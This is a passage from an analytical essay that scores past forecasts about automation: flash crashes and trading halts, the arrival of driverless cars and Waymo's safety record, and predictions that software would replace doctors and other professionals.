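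The official account has its critics. Cliff and his colleagues pointed to an analysis by the data company Nanex that reached rather different conclusions, and more than a year later Haldane thought nobody was sure of the cause. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London, with placing large fake orders that had contributed to the fall. He pleaded guilty the next year. A nervous market, a badly designed sale and some fake orders could all have played a part.

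A person had also chosen the program's settings. Waddell & Reed had sold a similar amount earlier that year over more than five hours, using a mixture of methods, while this sale took about twenty minutes. The program was automated rather than autonomous, and it followed the firm's instructions exactly.

### Knight Capital and the crashes that followed

After the flash crash of May 2010, several people warned that it could happen again. In *Why we still can't prevent flash crashes*, Leinweber (2011) called the problem one of the most important challenges in computer science and wanted supercomputing experts to work on it. cs4fn, a computing magazine for students, credits Cliff with predicting flash crashes as trading robots spread.

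Foresight's final report gave the clearest reasons to expect a market that would be easy to trade in most of the time but that nearly everyone would occasionally leave at once. High-frequency firms had taken over most of the work of standing ready to buy and sell, but they had little capital, held few shares and had no duty to keep trading when prices fell.

The warnings were correct. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 fell about 1% and recovered within minutes. Other sudden falls hit many American funds in August 2015, the British pound in October 2016, the yen in January 2019 and European shares in May 2022. In *Keeping Up With Fast Markets*, Chris Salmon of the Bank of England treated such "flash" events as a by-product of electronic trading.

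Knight Capital's failure in August 2012 barely moved most prices, but the firm needed a rescue within days. Knight handled a large part of American share trading, and its staff had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old program, which a new signal accidentally switched on. The program bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes because it did not record that it had already filled customers' orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

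Knight's staff were on the loop, since they could have switched the system off at any time. But this was not much use to them because they couldn't tell what the system was doing or which part was broken. At one point they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made things worse.

### What trading halts changed

In 2010, American exchanges already had a rule for halting the whole market, but it applied only if the Dow Jones index fell at least 10%, and the index fell about 9%. They had no common rule for halting trading in single shares. Regulators introduced one that June and replaced it in 2013 with "limit up-limit down".

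For most of the day, the system blocks trades in a large company's shares at prices more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. When the average is $40, the shares can't trade below $38 until the average moves or a pause ends. Shares that fell by the full 5% before each pause would take 14 pauses, or 70 minutes, to lose half their value, whereas Accenture's shares lost nearly all of their value in a few seconds.

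The pause gives people time to check whether there is real news, and gives trading programs time to return with sensible prices. In effect, it puts people back on the loop in a market that otherwise moves too fast for them to supervise. Leinweber was right that nobody could prevent flash crashes in 2011, but exchanges limited their depth with this very simple rule instead of the supercomputers he had hoped for.

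Halts also caused trouble. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Dealers price such a fund from the prices of the shares it holds, but many of those shares had not opened or had stopped trading. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The post-2010 rules had proved inadequate, according to another account in the AI Incident Database, and regulators revised them.

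Trading across the whole market now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. This happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On April 4, 2025, the index fell about 6% after President Trump announced new tariffs, not quite enough to stop trading. The following Monday, a false report that he might pause the tariffs sent the index up several percent within minutes, and it lost most of the gain soon after the White House denied the report. The episode closely resembled the one in 2013, except that this time the false report raised prices instead of lowering them.

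Cryptocurrency markets lack such halts. In October 2025, after another tariff announcement, cryptocurrency exchanges automatically closed about $19 billion of bets that traders had made with borrowed money. The forced sales lowered prices, which set off more forced sales. Some smaller coins lost most of their value within minutes before partly recovering, much as American shares had in 2010. The lack of halts was probably only part of the reason, because these coins are also much harder to sell in large amounts than big companies' shares.

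The Conversation's *if reforms aren't ramped up, the next one could spell global disaster* (2019) compared flash crashes to the tremors before a great earthquake. It was published too late to be included in the sample. No flash crash had caused a lasting financial crisis by December 2026. Trading halts are probably part of the reason. But the pound and the yen also recovered from flash crashes, and they trade across many venues with no common halt, so the main reason may be that investors soon buy assets that have become far too cheap.

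### The catastrophe that a computer would cause

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach and Indiana University philosopher Colin Allen predicted more broadly that within a few years a computer system would cause a catastrophe by making a decision without human oversight. In a blog post shortly before the book came out, Wallach and Allen (2008) called such a disaster "just a matter of time" and thought it would probably happen in circumstances that the system's designers could not have predicted.

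One possible example had already occurred before the prediction, in October 2007, when a partly automatic anti-aircraft gun in South Africa malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers. The prediction must therefore refer to something larger.

The 2010 crash is the obvious candidate for a catastrophe within a few years, though neither it nor Knight Capital's loss was one in the usual sense. The crash briefly wiped out about $1 trillion of market value, but most of that came back the same afternoon and nobody died. Knight Capital's loss was permanent, but it fell mainly on one company's shareholders.

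A better match came roughly ten years after the prediction. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor gave false readings to a program that adjusted the aircraft's tail, and the program repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Pilots could switch the program off, but Boeing had left it out of their manuals, and the first crew probably did not know it existed.

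The prediction is therefore rated late. A stricter reader might call it wrong, because the pilots were present and could in principle have intervened. Wallach and Allen's explanation fits the events less well than their prediction does, because the program followed simple fixed rules and engineers could easily have foreseen that a single sensor might fail.

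## Forecasts of driverless cars

Programs took over share trading quickly because exchanges already handled trades as electronic messages. A driverless car has to use roads built for people and interpret paint, cones, hand signals and how pedestrians are standing. Even so, between 2012 and 2015 several well-known people and companies forecast that such cars would be ready within two to seven years.

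A forecast that "self-driving cars" will arrive by some year can mean at least four things, which came true at very different times, if at all:

| Claim | When it first came true |
|---|---|
| A car can drive itself on a good day, with a person ready to take over | The 1990s, in demonstrations on motorways |
| A taxi service runs in one city with nobody at the wheel | October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona |
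| Anyone can buy a car that needs no driver | Not by December 2026 |
| Machines do most of the driving | Not by December 2026 |

### What the forecasters promised

On September 25, 2012, at Google's headquarters, California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars. Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin, said there that "you can count on one hand the number of years" before ordinary people could experience self-driving cars, according to eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that Brin had not said anything about filling the roads.

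Other reporters at the ceremony recorded different claims. The Los Angeles Times' *Brown signs bill regulating self-driving cars in California* reported that Brin said the cars could be safe on public streets within a handful of years. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported that Brin expected them to be commercially available within a decade. This report scores the five-year version. Brin talked about helping blind people and cars that would drop off their owners and park themselves, so he probably meant cars with nobody driving.

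Nissan (2013) announced that it would be ready with "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020", at realistic prices. Carlos Ghosn, who ran the company, said he was "committing" to this, which makes it partly a target, but Nissan was also telling buyers what to expect. It did not make clear how autonomous the cars would be. The car it demonstrated could keep to its lane or change lanes on a highway, but Nissan also promised "true independence" to people with disabilities, who would need a car that never required them to take over.

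Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, made the most quoted promise in his March 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*. He said it was hard to say when the cars would be ready, but that his elder son could get a driving licence in four and a half years and his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". That is a target, so it is not scored. He did make a forecast that autumn, when reporters asked when people might be able to buy such a car and he indicated about four years, according to Fortune (2015).

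Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, was bolder and expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years", with fewer accidents than a human driver would have (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). He thought regulators would take at least another year to approve it. Fifteen months earlier, he had predicted five or six years. Musk said that a demonstration is easy but that it is hard to make software work on millions of roads in snow, rain and dust, and he talked about "8 billion corner cases". He still thought that thousands of people could solve these problems in two years.

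The longest-range forecast came from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Its *Look Ma, No Hands! Driverless Vehicles* (2012) predicted that autonomous vehicles would account for "up to 75 percent" of cars on the road by 2040. It is fair to read this as a large majority, because the headline had them "dominating the roadway", although "up to" literally allows any smaller share, including zero.

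Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked on automated driving for decades and was the best-known sceptic. In *Road Vehicle Automation History, Opportunities and Challenges*, Shladover (2015) expected cars that let their drivers sleep on some highways to start appearing in "2020 – 2025?". He put cars that could drive everywhere "many decades" away, and listed automated taxis with them.

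| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can experience it within five years | The public could ride with nobody at the wheel from October 2020 | Late |
| Nissan, 2013: several self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan sold cars that steer themselves on highways while the driver watches the road | Partly right |
| Urmson, 2015: Google's car on sale in about four years | Google's project became Waymo, which sold rides but not cars | Wrong |
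| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Teslas could drive on most roads with a person supervising, but without one only in a few places | Partly right |
| IEEE, 2012: up to 75% of cars by 2040 | Driverless cars were a tiny share of all cars | Not yet due |
| Shladover, 2015: cars whose drivers can sleep on some highways, from 2020 to 2025 | Driverless taxis used freeways from late 2025, but private cars still needed an alert driver | Partly right |
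| Shladover, 2015: automated taxis many decades away | They opened to the public five years later | Wrong, too slow |
| Shladover, 2015: driving everywhere many decades away | No car could do this | Not yet due |

Every forecast here that missed expected change too soon, except Shladover's about taxis. The verdicts for Nissan and Musk are generous, because both promised a car that didn't need its driver. Urmson's forecast is the most instructive, because he would have been only about a year early if he had said that people in one city would be able to hail a driverless car in four years.

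The IEEE's forecast has fourteen years left but looks close to impossible. The United States has roughly 290 million cars and light trucks, and Americans buy about 16 million new ones a year. Replacing 75% of them would take more than thirteen years, so for the forecast to come true, every new vehicle from about mid-2027 would have to be driverless. Shared taxis could each replace several private cars, but that probably wouldn't shorten the time enough. The IEEE's experts also expected public trust to be the largest obstacle, but passengers took to the cars quite readily once companies offered rides.

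### Why taxis came before cars for sale

Google could have tried to sell a car much earlier. In autumn 2012 it lent Lexus cars to employees outside the project, who drove to the freeway themselves and then switched on the self-driving feature, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). They had promised to pay attention, but Urmson described one man who, with the car going 65 miles an hour, noticed that his phone battery was low, turned round to search his bag for a laptop and cable, and plugged the phone in.

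Urmson concluded that the better the technology got, the less reliable the driver would become, because people stop paying attention when a car needs their help once a year instead of once a day. Google therefore stopped trying to divide the driving between person and car, and aimed for a car that needed no driver. This was much harder, but a company that owns its taxis can make it easier by choosing the streets, avoiding bad weather and inspecting every car each night. A private buyer expects the car to handle trips such as a drive to the mountains in January.

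Shladover also worried about inattentive drivers, but he expected driverless cars to come to freeways first because freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights. Waymo instead carried the public on city streets for five years before it offered them freeway rides. Freeway driving is simpler most of the time, but stopping in a lane at 65 miles an hour can kill someone, whereas a car that can't handle a situation at 25 can usually stop safely.

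### Rare events and maps

Urmson roughly calculated how reliable the software has to be. People make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 a mile, so to match people it can make only one such mistake in 100 million decisions. A system that was right 99.9999% of the time would make a wrong decision every 1,000 miles. Most wrong decisions are harmless, but the software still has to be far more reliable than a good demonstration requires.

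The remaining mistakes tend to come from situations that engineers have rarely or never seen. Urmson's cars once encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles in the road. Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles by August 2012, so there was a 74% chance that they had never encountered a given hazard that occurs on average once in a million miles. A fleet giving half a million rides a week, at an assumed four miles each, would encounter that hazard about twice a week.

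Google (2012) listed snow-covered roads and temporary construction signals among the things its cars had yet to master. The cars stopped at construction zones and a person had to take over, according to The Day's *Google’s Brin joins California Gov. Jerry Brown at driverless car law signing* (2012). In 2026, construction zones were still causing Waymo serious trouble.

Detailed maps make driving easier to automate. Before Waymo opens in a city, it records the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, and the car works out its position by matching what its sensors detect to the map. The car does not have to find every stop sign from scratch, so its software can be used mainly to track whatever moves. But somebody has to map each city and keep the map up to date. This partly explains why the service spread one city at a time and why roadworks, which make the map wrong overnight, are so awkward.

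### How many miles it takes to prove that a car is safer

Even if a driverless car had been safer than a human driver in 2015, proving it would have taken many years, because people rarely crash. Shladover calculated that Americans drive about 3.3 million hours between fatal crashes.

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. Call this rate *r*, and suppose that a driverless car is exactly as dangerous. The chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is then e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the car is safer, we need this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives:

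*n* = ln(20) ÷ *r* = 3.0 ÷ 0.000000012 ≈ 250 million miles

A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than eleven years to drive that distance. As of 2012, Google's cars had driven about one eight-hundredth of it.

That assumes nobody dies. Each death during the test raises the distance:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
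| 2 | 525 million |

The test takes far longer if the car is only slightly safer than a person. If it were actually 20% safer, the hundred cars would have to drive about 5.6 billion miles, which would take more than 250 years, to distinguish the improvement from chance. Changing the software also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because they tested somewhat different software.

In December 2015 Musk suggested gathering this evidence by running Tesla's software in "shadow mode" in customers' cars, recording what it would have done while a person drove. This collects miles quickly, but it can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the software's choices. In the end, the only practical way to collect enough evidence was to start a small service before it was proven safe and expand it as the record grew.

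Injury rates can be compared sooner than death rates because injuries are much more common. Waymo found that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the analysis covered 271 million driverless miles and calls the results promising but dependent on the method.

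A gap that large can't be luck, but the comparison could be unfair because Waymo chooses where its cars drive and did the analysis itself. However, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found a large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes cautioned in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026) that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous cars than for human drivers. Even if the true reduction is well below either figure, Waymo's cars are very probably safer than human drivers on the streets where they run.

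The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the average American rate, about three people would die in the 271 million miles Waymo had driven. Its cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025, and in both another vehicle hit the Waymo. If those two deaths count, Waymo would need about 525 million miles, nearly twice its total, to show that its death rate is below the average.

### The people who help stuck cars

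Driverless taxis also depend on people in offices. When a Waymo car's software can't determine whether a road is closed, it sends pictures and a question to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a path, and the software controls how the car follows it. These workers can't react quickly enough to prevent a crash. People are therefore effectively in the loop for some unusual situations, but not for ordinary driving.

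In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars, while each of the Air Force's Reapers normally needed its own crew. The main difference is that a taxi that can't handle a situation can stop and wait for advice.

Remote assistance works only if few cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software was programmed to handle dark junctions, but many cars still sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. The requests built up, cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. Forecasters who imagined machines replacing drivers one for one generally left out the workers who answer these requests.

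### Waymo and its rivals in 2026

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo operated in 13 areas of the United States according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15 by another count.

On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and on November 11 barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix and Miami, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi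 rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and said that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit.

The department said that similar incidents had happened in May, so this was a recurring fault in a situation that Google had identified in 2012. The fault does not invalidate the safety record, which comes mostly from city streets, but it means that the service was still some way from going everywhere a human taxi driver would.

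Waymo's American rivals were well behind. General Motors' Cruise lost its California permit in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. GM stopped funding the taxi project a year later. Tesla began offering taxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and removed the employee from some cars the following January. Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, using vehicles with no steering wheel.

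The closest competitor was the Chinese search company Baidu, which reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide also ran driverless taxis in several Chinese cities, and WeRide had expanded to Abu Dhabi. Companies in at least two countries had therefore moved well beyond demonstrations, using much the same combination of mapped areas, company-owned cars and remote help.

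Driverless cars still account for a very small share of driving. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so they cover the 271 million miles in Waymo's safety analysis about every 45 minutes.

### Whether the sceptics were too slow

The forecasts predicted driverless taxis too late. That judgment is a little harsh on Shladover, because his slides considered limited automation on some urban streets separately. But he listed taxis under cars that must be able to go everywhere, and a taxi that covers most of one city turned out to be useful enough to sell. In his 2016 *Scientific American* article, *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, he explained that limiting where a vehicle operates makes automation much more feasible, but he applied this to car parks, campuses, bus lanes and freeways rather than whole districts of a city.

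Sceptics predicted when driverless cars would go on sale more accurately than enthusiasts did. According to Fortune, most car executives in 2015 thought a commercial self-driving car was at least a decade away, and eleven years later no car that could do without a driver was on sale. S&P Global Mobility (2023) did not expect drive-anywhere cars to be on sale before 2035. By 2019 Urmson himself expected robot cars in a handful of places within five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*

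Shladover's own date for cars that can drive in every situation was 2075. He used to say that such cars would not arrive until after 2040, but people began quoting him as predicting 2040, so he chose a later year. He said they might come sooner, "but not by much".

That date now looks too late. Shladover doubted that machine learning would help much, partly because two identical cars that learned from different traffic would behave differently, and nobody could test them all. Companies avoided this problem by training the software centrally, testing one version and sending it to every car. Driverless cars came to depend on learning systems to recognise objects and predict what other people will do, and these systems have improved much faster than he expected.

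## Forecasts that software would replace the judgement of doctors and other professionals

Shladover underestimated how quickly machine learning would improve, as did some people who forecast the future of office and hospital work. Between 2011 and 2015, an investor, a computer company, two Oxford researchers, an economist and nearly 2,000 technology experts published views on how far software would replace doctors, lawyers, lenders and writers.

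These forecasts concern both whether software can do a professional's work and whether people let it make the decisions. By 2026 software had gone much further on the first than on the second, so the same forecast can look right or wrong depending on which one a reader checks.

### Khosla and the 80 percent

Vinod Khosla, an investor who co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published his forecast in TechCrunch in January 2012. His firm, Khosla Ventures, also posted the article as *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* He expected that "within 10-15 years" he would be able to ask a descendant of Siri, the iPhone's assistant, for a medical opinion far more accurate than an average doctor's was in 2012. His forecast assumed that investment would continue and that the American Medical Association would not block the technology politically.

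He argued that most visits to a doctor end in a routine diagnosis based on a few simple checks and what the patient says. A computer can store every past test result, the whole drug reference book and the latest research, which is more than any doctor can remember. He also thought 90% of diagnosis was easier than the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which IBM's Watson computer had won the year before.

The article did not forecast that technology would replace 80% of doctors, which is the claim people remember, but it came close. Khosla wrote that "eventually, we won't need the average doctor", and that a world mostly without doctors, or at least without average ones, was more likely than not. He set no date for this, and thought medicine would need the top 10 or 20% of doctors for at least two more decades. That August he spoke at a conference in San Francisco. *Vinod Khosla* (Liu, 2012), an account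 by a family doctor in the audience, said in its headline that technology would replace "80 percent of docs". *Vinod Khosla bets big on big data* (Lev-Ram, 2013) reported that this would happen "someday". According to Citeline's *Machines Can Replace 80% Of What Doctors Do*, Khosla told another conference that machines could replace 80% of a typical doctor's functions in the near future.

Replacing 80% of doctors would put most of them out of work, but if software replaced 80% of each doctor's functions, they might all keep their jobs by spending the time on patients who now wait months for an appointment. The clearest date comes from Khosla's slides, *2030*. In the full title, he asks whether medicine in that year will be "20% doctor included", and he called the slides an exercise in speculation.

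### Watson and cancer

IBM began applying Watson to medicine soon after the quiz show. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, started training it in 2012 to recommend treatments. In October 2013 MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, announced that it would use Watson in a campaign to end cancer.

IBM usually described Watson as an adviser to doctors, and its larger promises are too vague to score because they had no date or measure. In February 2011 it said the first commercial medical products should be ready in 18 to 24 months, and it announced some in February 2013. That claim is outside the sample because launching a product does not move any decision from a person to a machine.

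IBM's products disappointed. MD Anderson spent about $62 million on its project and shelved it in 2016 without using the system to treat patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. IBM's engineers and the New York doctors had trained the system largely on small numbers of invented patients. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

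Some hospitals did report good results. Doctors in Bengaluru compared Watson's advice with their own decisions on 638 breast cancer cases and found that the two agreed 93% of the time. However, agreement is a weak test, because a program that always agreed with the doctors would also make all their mistakes.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

The most quoted number of the period comes from Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of "computerisation", by which they meant automation with computer-controlled equipment. They worked as follows:

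1. They took 702 occupations, covering 138 million jobs, from a US government database that describes the skills and tasks of each one.
2. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They labelled each one 1 if existing technology could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.
3. They chose nine measures of what computers found hard. Three concerned working with the hands or in cramped spaces, two concerned creativity, and four concerned dealing with people, such as persuasion and care.
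4. They trained a statistical model to predict the labels from the nine measures, and used it to score all 702 occupations.
5. They called a score above 0.7 high risk and a score below 0.3 low risk.

The model, a Gaussian process classifier, first gives each occupation a number *f* for how automatable it seems, based on how closely its nine measures resemble those of the labelled occupations. It then turns *f* into a probability:

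*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*f*))

If *f* is 0, the probability is 50%. If *f* is 2, it is 88%, and if *f* is −5.5, it is about 0.4%, which is roughly the score for doctors.

Frey and Osborne tested the model a hundred times by training it on half of the labels and predicting the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. That is a good result, but it shows only that the labels followed a consistent pattern. If the researchers were wrong about which tasks would be hard for computers, the model repeated their mistake in its predictions for the other 632 occupations.

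The model's estimates could also contradict the researchers' own labels. The researchers had labelled waiters 0, meaning not automatable, but the model put the chance that the job was automatable at 94%. The United States had about 2.2 million waiters, so this one difference accounts for about 1.6 of the 47 percentage points.

### Why a risk of automation is not a forecast of job losses

The 94% score that Frey and Osborne gave waiters is the probability that technology could do the whole job at some point, "perhaps a decade or two" away, not the share of waiters who will lose their jobs. They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would be lost. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and they did not count jobs that software changes without eliminating.

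They also left out demand. Suppose software takes over 40% of the work of 100 accountants, so that 60 can do what 100 did before. If accounting then becomes cheaper and clients buy two-thirds more of it, the firms need 100 accountants again. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a score of 94%, but the number in the United States grew from roughly 1.3 million in 2012 to nearly 1.6 million in 2024.

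Still, readers had reason to take the number as a forecast of lost jobs. The same paper described the probabilities as "a rough timeline" and said that computers were likely to replace most workers in transport and logistics in a first wave. Most of its caveats are in a section on limitations near the end.

The 47% figure is too vague to score. Frey and Osborne themselves noted that nobody can tell whether an occupation is automatable until someone automates it, at "some indeterminate point in the future".

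### The jobs that look misplaced

It is easier to check the paper's forecast that computers were unlikely to replace people in creative and social occupations over the next decade or two. According to the paper, a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's to make a subtle joke, and programmers would have to state human creative values clearly enough to encode them.

Language models overcame both obstacles. They acquired the knowledge by training on a large part of everything people have written, and they learned what people value from examples and ratings, so nobody had to write those values down.

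| Occupation | Score in 2013 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | AI could draft most kinds of text |
| Application software developers | 4.2% | AI wrote a large share of new code |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | AI had proved major open conjectures |
| Roofers | 90% | People did nearly all the work |
| Waiters | 94% | People served most tables |
| Landscapers and groundskeepers | 95% | Robots mowed some lawns, and people did most of the rest |
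| Telemarketers | 99% | AI could hold a sales call |

The score for software developers is odd, because Frey and Osborne wrote elsewhere that computers might soon be able to do much of software engineering and that programs would probably write better code than people eventually. Those written predictions were more accurate than the score their model produced.

The paper's averages show one reason it misplaced manual jobs. High-risk occupations needed more manual dexterity than low-risk ones (36 versus 22 on a scale from 0 to 100), although dexterity was supposed to protect a job from automation. Originality followed the expected pattern, at 32 for high-risk occupations and 51 for low-risk ones. The ranking therefore depended heavily on creative and social skills, where computers then improved fastest.

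The need for social skill in writing was also less of an obstacle than forecasters expected. In 2023 researchers in California compared a chatbot's answers to 195 medical questions with answers that doctors had posted online. Health professionals who did not know the source of each answer rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic, and 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were busy volunteers who wrote short replies, so the comparison favours the chatbot. Even so, machines can clearly sound caring in writing, though lifting a frail patient out of bed is still much harder for them.

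A 2004 book claimed that a left turn across traffic was too complicated for a computer, and Google announced its driverless cars six years later. Frey and Osborne criticised that claim, but the limits they predicted for computers in creative work held for about ten years.

### Autor and tacit judgement

David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected less change than they did. He first presented his argument at a central bankers' conference in August 2014 and developed it in Autor (2015), *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* His argument rests on what he called Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we know more than we can tell". For example, a child can recognise a chair but can't write down the rules for recognising one. Programmers can't automate such a task if they have to write down its rules.

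Autor described two ways round this. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, as in a car factory where robots fit windscreens into identical new cars, though replacing a broken windscreen on an old car still takes a technician. Alternatively, a program can learn to recognise chairs from thousands of pictures of them. He called the results of this second method "uncannily accurate at times; typically only so-so". Some researchers thought more data and computing power would bring it up to human level, and others thought it would always miss the important exceptions.

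The first group was largely right about language, images and diagnosis. Autor correctly identified how computers would acquire tacit judgement but doubted that they would soon acquire much of it.

His conclusion about jobs held up better. He did not expect machines to take over the vast majority of tasks soon, and they had not done so by December 2026. He also predicted that many middle-skill jobs would survive for decades because they combine technical tasks with flexibility and personal contact, and separating these would lower the quality of the work. One of his examples was the radiology technician, who operates the scanner and positions the patient. The number of these technicians in the United States grew by more than 10% between 2012 and 2024.

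### Pew's divided experts

In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked experts whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 who answered, 48% thought so and 52% did not (*AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, 2014). Pew invited people known for their views on the internet, and replying was voluntary, so the split does not represent experts in general.

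The majority had different reasons. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors, argued that technology had historically created more jobs than it destroyed. Others thought that people would always be needed for empathy and creativity, or that laws and customs would slow the change. David Clark of MIT thought the period was too short, and did not expect autonomous devices to be truly autonomous by 2025.

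On the other side, Jerry Michalski, who ran a business network, said automation was already taking the jobs of X-ray technicians. This was close to the opposite of Autor's forecast, and it was wrong. Tom Standage of *The Economist* made the stronger argument that earlier technological revolutions had happened more slowly, giving people more time to retrain. John Markoff of *The New York Times* complained that Pew had not let him answer "too hard to predict".

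### How well machines diagnose

Microsoft researchers gave an AI system and doctors the same simulated patients to diagnose. The AI or doctor started with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and saw only the results they requested. This is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because they had to work out what to ask.

King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that their system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the doctors' rate. MAI-DxO directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who question each other's ideas. OpenAI's o3, a publicly available model, diagnosed about 79% correctly without MAI-DxO.

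The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether this was a fair comparison. The 21 American and British doctors were not allowed to look anything up, and the journal publishes these cases because they are unusual. A family doctor is good at recognising common illnesses and would normally refer a patient with a baffling one to a specialist.

A second study, published in *Science* in October 2026, dealt with both objections by letting doctors use reference materials and adding more typical emergency cases. On the very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and the doctors 36%. The gap was smaller on the emergency cases but still large, with the AI right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

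These are simulations, in which nobody has to examine a confused patient or notice that one is lying. There is also some evidence from real clinics. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported that across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than clinicians without the software.

Khosla, however, had imagined a patient asking a phone. Researchers at Oxford tested this with about 1,300 people in Britain, who used chatbots to work out what was wrong in invented medical scenarios. When given the full descriptions, the models on their own identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models identified one less than 35% of the time, because they left out important details or misunderstood the answers. The study used models from 2024, and later ones are better at asking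 follow-up questions.

Khosla's forecast about accuracy is therefore rated correct. Proof from real patients with phones would be stronger evidence, but he forecast how good the opinion would be, and the gap in the 2026 results is too large for the lack of such proof to matter much. His reasons were only half right, because he expected the improvement to come from wristbands, genetic tests and millions of patient records, and it came mostly from models trained on text.

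### What software may decide alone

Hospitals use a lot of AI but let it make very few final decisions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first program that can make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image. It checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, then either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

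A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women tested a more typical arrangement. Two radiologists normally read each scan, but in the trial, software sorted the scans by risk and only the riskiest went to two readers. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, though a person still read every scan.

Lenders have automated far more of their decisions. Upstart, an American company that assesses borrowers for banks, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of its loans went through without human involvement. A lender knows how much money it loses on a bad loan, and it makes so many loans that it can measure its software's errors within months. Large mortgages and business loans still usually involve a person.

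It is harder to tell what employers let software decide. Workday, whose programs many large companies use to handle job applications, stated in a US court case that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software. That total includes applications that people rejected. The man who sued Workday received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions.

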